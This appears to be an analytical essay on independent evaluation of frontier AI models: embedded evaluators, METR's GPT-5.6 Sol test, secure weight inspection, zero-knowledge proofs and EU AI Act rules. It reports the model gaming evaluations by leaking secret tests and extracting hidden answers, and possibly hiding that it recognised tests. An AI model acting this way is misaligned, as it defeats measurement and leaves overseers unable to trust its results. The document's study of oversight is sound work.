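The terms changed in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), they can publish their conclusions without a veto. Anthropic can still redact confidential information. The company says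 that some of what evaluators see could help malicious users and that some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. The contract let METR disclose that evidence had been redacted, and METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

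The two organisations also disagreed in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can't settle the disagreement because so much of the evidence is confidential, but they can compare METR's judgement with Anthropic's, which is better than having only Anthropic's. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for this work, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

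Accenture, a consultancy that will also place evaluators inside Anthropic, is paid. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate, but a consultancy can depend financially on a client without owning shares in it. Anthropic acknowledges this problem, and Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company would prefer pooled or government funding. Anthropic also concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

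Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted by EconoTimes, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Nobody else can rerun an embedded evaluation unless the company admits them too. But evaluators inside a company can examine models that the public has never seen. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including unedited reasoning.

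### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave METR (2026) early access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Through an API, METR tested the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without some of its guardrails. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI provided a guide to setting up its coding software for outside tests and answered a questionnaire about risk.

METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. In simplified form, it fits the results to the curve

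P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of a task, h is the time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

The model cheated too often for METR to measure its time horizon reliably. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to mark the final one. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard software, and the time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

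| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | – |

The top of the second range is more than five years of full-time work. The Decoder points out that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so METR had little data for estimating the upper end of the curve even before it excluded any attempts. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

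It nevertheless concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. The conclusion is plausible, but part of the evidence came from the developer.

The cheating problem came from the model's behaviour and the design of the tasks, so publishing the weights would not have solved it. But it would have let another group repair the tasks and run the same model again years later, and let METR publish without anyone's permission. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. Both sides understood informally that the review was only for confidential material, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied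 on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". By contrast, METR lists its 2025 tests of the open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen as "No company involvement".

METR mostly tested what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, not whether it had dangerous aims. It found the model's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, reasoning that a company that detects and reports obvious cheating would probably also notice something worse. It would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that ordinary testing before release can't distinguish a model that behaves better from one that hides its misbehaviour, and that evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems to do so.

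Another early tester, Apollo Research, found a possible example of this problem. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, GPT-5.6 Sol stated far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. It may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without writing that it had.

### Access programmes for researchers

Companies also run programmes for people who aren't under contract to evaluate their models. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program supports work on new benchmarks, for example. Its Cyber Verification Program lets approved security professionals use its models without some of the safeguards against hacking.

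Researchers in these programmes can usually publish more freely than a contractor, and others with the same access can repeat their experiments until the company retires the model. Most still work through an API, which limits what they can examine, and the company chooses who gets access. It could let an independent panel choose instead, as observatories do when panels of astronomers decide who may use a telescope. That would make it harder for the company to favour friendly researchers or turn away critics.

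### Inspecting weights in a secure facility

An inspector could also work directly with the weights without taking a copy. The developer would load the model onto a computer with no outside connection, in a guarded room. The inspector would run their own test programs there, and someone would check the results for confidential information before they left the room. This would allow tests that an API rules out, such as using gradients to search for attacks, reading activations and trying to remove safeguards by fine-tuning.

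Closed software offers a precedent. From 2010, a centre in Banbury, England, examined code from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on behalf of the British authorities. Huawei paid for the centre, and a board chaired by a senior British security official later oversaw it. Despite the funding, the centre found serious faults in Huawei's engineering. In 2019 the board said it could give only limited assurance, partly because the inspectors had trouble confirming that British networks were running the code they had read.

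An AI inspector would need to confirm that the weights under inspection are the ones the public service runs. The developer could publish a hash of the weights, and the inspector could check it against the file provided for inspection. The inspector could then send the same prompts to that model and the public service and compare the answers, as outsiders already do with companies that host open-weight models. Filters and small rounding differences would complicate the comparison, but weights, unlike source code, don't have to be compiled before they run.

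A second team could repeat the inspection if the developer kept the file and let the team in. But each visit adds some risk of theft. If every visit carried a 0.1% chance of a leak, 100 visits would carry a chance of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. A developer worried about theft will therefore want few inspections, even though the public would benefit from many.

### Proving which model gave an answer

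Cryptography could let anyone confirm that a particular model produced a particular answer, even if they never see the weights. The developer first publishes a commitment

c = H(w, r)

where H is a hash function, w is the weights and r is a secret random number. The developer can't change w later without changing c. An outsider then sends an input x, and the developer returns the answer y with a proof that it knows some w and r for which

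H(w, r) = c and f(x; w) = y

A zero-knowledge proof shows that an output came from the weights the developer cryptographically committed to, without revealing anything else about those weights. A developer that secretly switched to another model could no longer produce a valid proof for the old commitment.

It may seem that checking a calculation should take as long as doing it. A simple example shows why it need not. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers. If A and B each have n rows and n columns, the ordinary way to calculate C = AB takes n³ multiplications. To check a claimed answer, someone can pick a random list v of zeros and ones and test whether

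A(Bv) = Cv

Each check takes about 3n² multiplications. If C is wrong, a check with one random list detects the error at least half the time, so 20 checks with separate random lists miss it less than once in a million. For n = 10,000, the 20 checks take about 170 times less work than the original multiplication. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate versions of this idea that also keep A and B secret.

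Making the proof is much harder than checking it. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported proving a full calculation by a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights used, a proof for a model that used a trillion weights for each answer would take up to 19 hours on the same hardware. Developers could save computation by proving only a random sample of answers. They could also use processors that sign a record of which program and weights were run, but then outsiders would have to trust the processor's maker.

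Such proofs would prevent the kind of confusion that arose over Llama 4, when Meta advertised the score of a version it hadn't released, because the model that earned the published score and the model served to the public would have to match the same commitment. But a proof shows only which model answered, not whether the questions were hard enough or the answer was harmless. A model with a backdoor would pass as easily as one without. Outsiders would also need to choose their questions after the developer had published the commitment, because otherwise the developer could train a model to do well on them.

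### What the law requires

Most of these arrangements depend on the developer's consent. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

The European Union has gone furthest in giving a regulator access to closed models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access through an API or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The developer no longer chooses its tester, which removes one of the main weaknesses of contracted evaluation. The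 experts may still come from a small pool. METR, for instance, provides technical help to the Commission's AI Office and also works with the companies.

The Act sets fewer requirements for open source models. If a developer publishes the weights, describes the model's design and lets people freely use, change and share the model, the developer doesn't have to keep technical documentation ready for regulators or supply information to companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

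The weights can only partly replace the documents, which weakens the case for this exemption. The documents cover how the developer trained and tested the model, and outsiders can't work out most of this from the weights.

The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". Their developers must also test them against attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, whether or not they publish the weights. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate is six operations for each weight and each token of training text. Llama 3.1 405B learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

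6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

which is well over the limit. Kimi K2 has more than twice as many weights but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token. Trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, it comes to about 3 × 10²⁴, which is under the limit. The Commission can also place a model in the group on other grounds, and it may need to do so if efficient designs let capable models stay below the threshold.

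A code of practice published in July 2025 helps developers comply with the Act, but signing it is voluntary. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel explained in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that the code recognises how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release and puts more emphasis on safeguards and documentation beforehand. They also complained that outsiders could not verify whether companies followed their own safety frameworks. Meta, for example, had just released the weights of its most advanced models without publishing an assessment against its framework, so outsiders could test the models but could not tell whether Meta had kept its commitments.

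Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before those standards exist. The accord is voluntary, and the public will learn little from the audits unless the auditors can publish what they find.

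Dario Amodei's proposal for compulsory tests would go further. In the reply Anthropic published in July, he says testing would have to be global to be effective, with China taking part. This is hard to dispute for open-weight models, because once any one country lets its developers publish a model, people everywhere can download it.

### Widening access in stages

Project Glasswing is a staged release, in which access widens as evidence of safety accumulates. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join the original 50 or so if they met the company's requirements. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 first as a limited preview while it continued testing.

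The last stage could be publishing the weights, or something short of that. Özcan and colleagues suggest that in future only verified users might get the weights of some advanced models, and only for approved purposes, much as some medical databases restrict access today. These users could do nearly everything that published weights allow. But each would hold a copy that could leak, and a single leak would have much the same effect as publication.

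The advantage of staged release over immediate publication is that a developer can stop if an early group finds something alarming. How much the developer learns depends on whom it admits. If 200 vetted organisations use a model and none misuses it, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate of misuse among similar organisations is below about 3/200, or 1.5%. The result is almost no evidence about the people the vetting excluded, who are the most likely to misuse the model after a wider release. Attacks by skilled testers are better evidence than a trial in which vetted customers cause no problems.

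A more basic objection is that whoever controls the stages also controls who may check the developer's claims. A company can leave out its harshest critics without having to say why, and those it admits may keep quiet to protect their access. A government may also decide who gets access. The blogger thezvi wrote in *GPT-5.6* that at first only people the White House had specifically approved could use the model. A government might have good security reasons for such a list, but it could also use one to protect a favoured company from scrutiny.

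Developers could answer much of this objection by publishing the rules for admission, letting an independent body apply them, and guaranteeing testers the right to publish anything that doesn't help attackers. They could also state in advance what evidence would move a model to the next stage. These commitments wouldn't bind a government, though. Taken literally, the American order of June 2026 barring foreign nationals from Mythos 5 also applied to AISI's staff.
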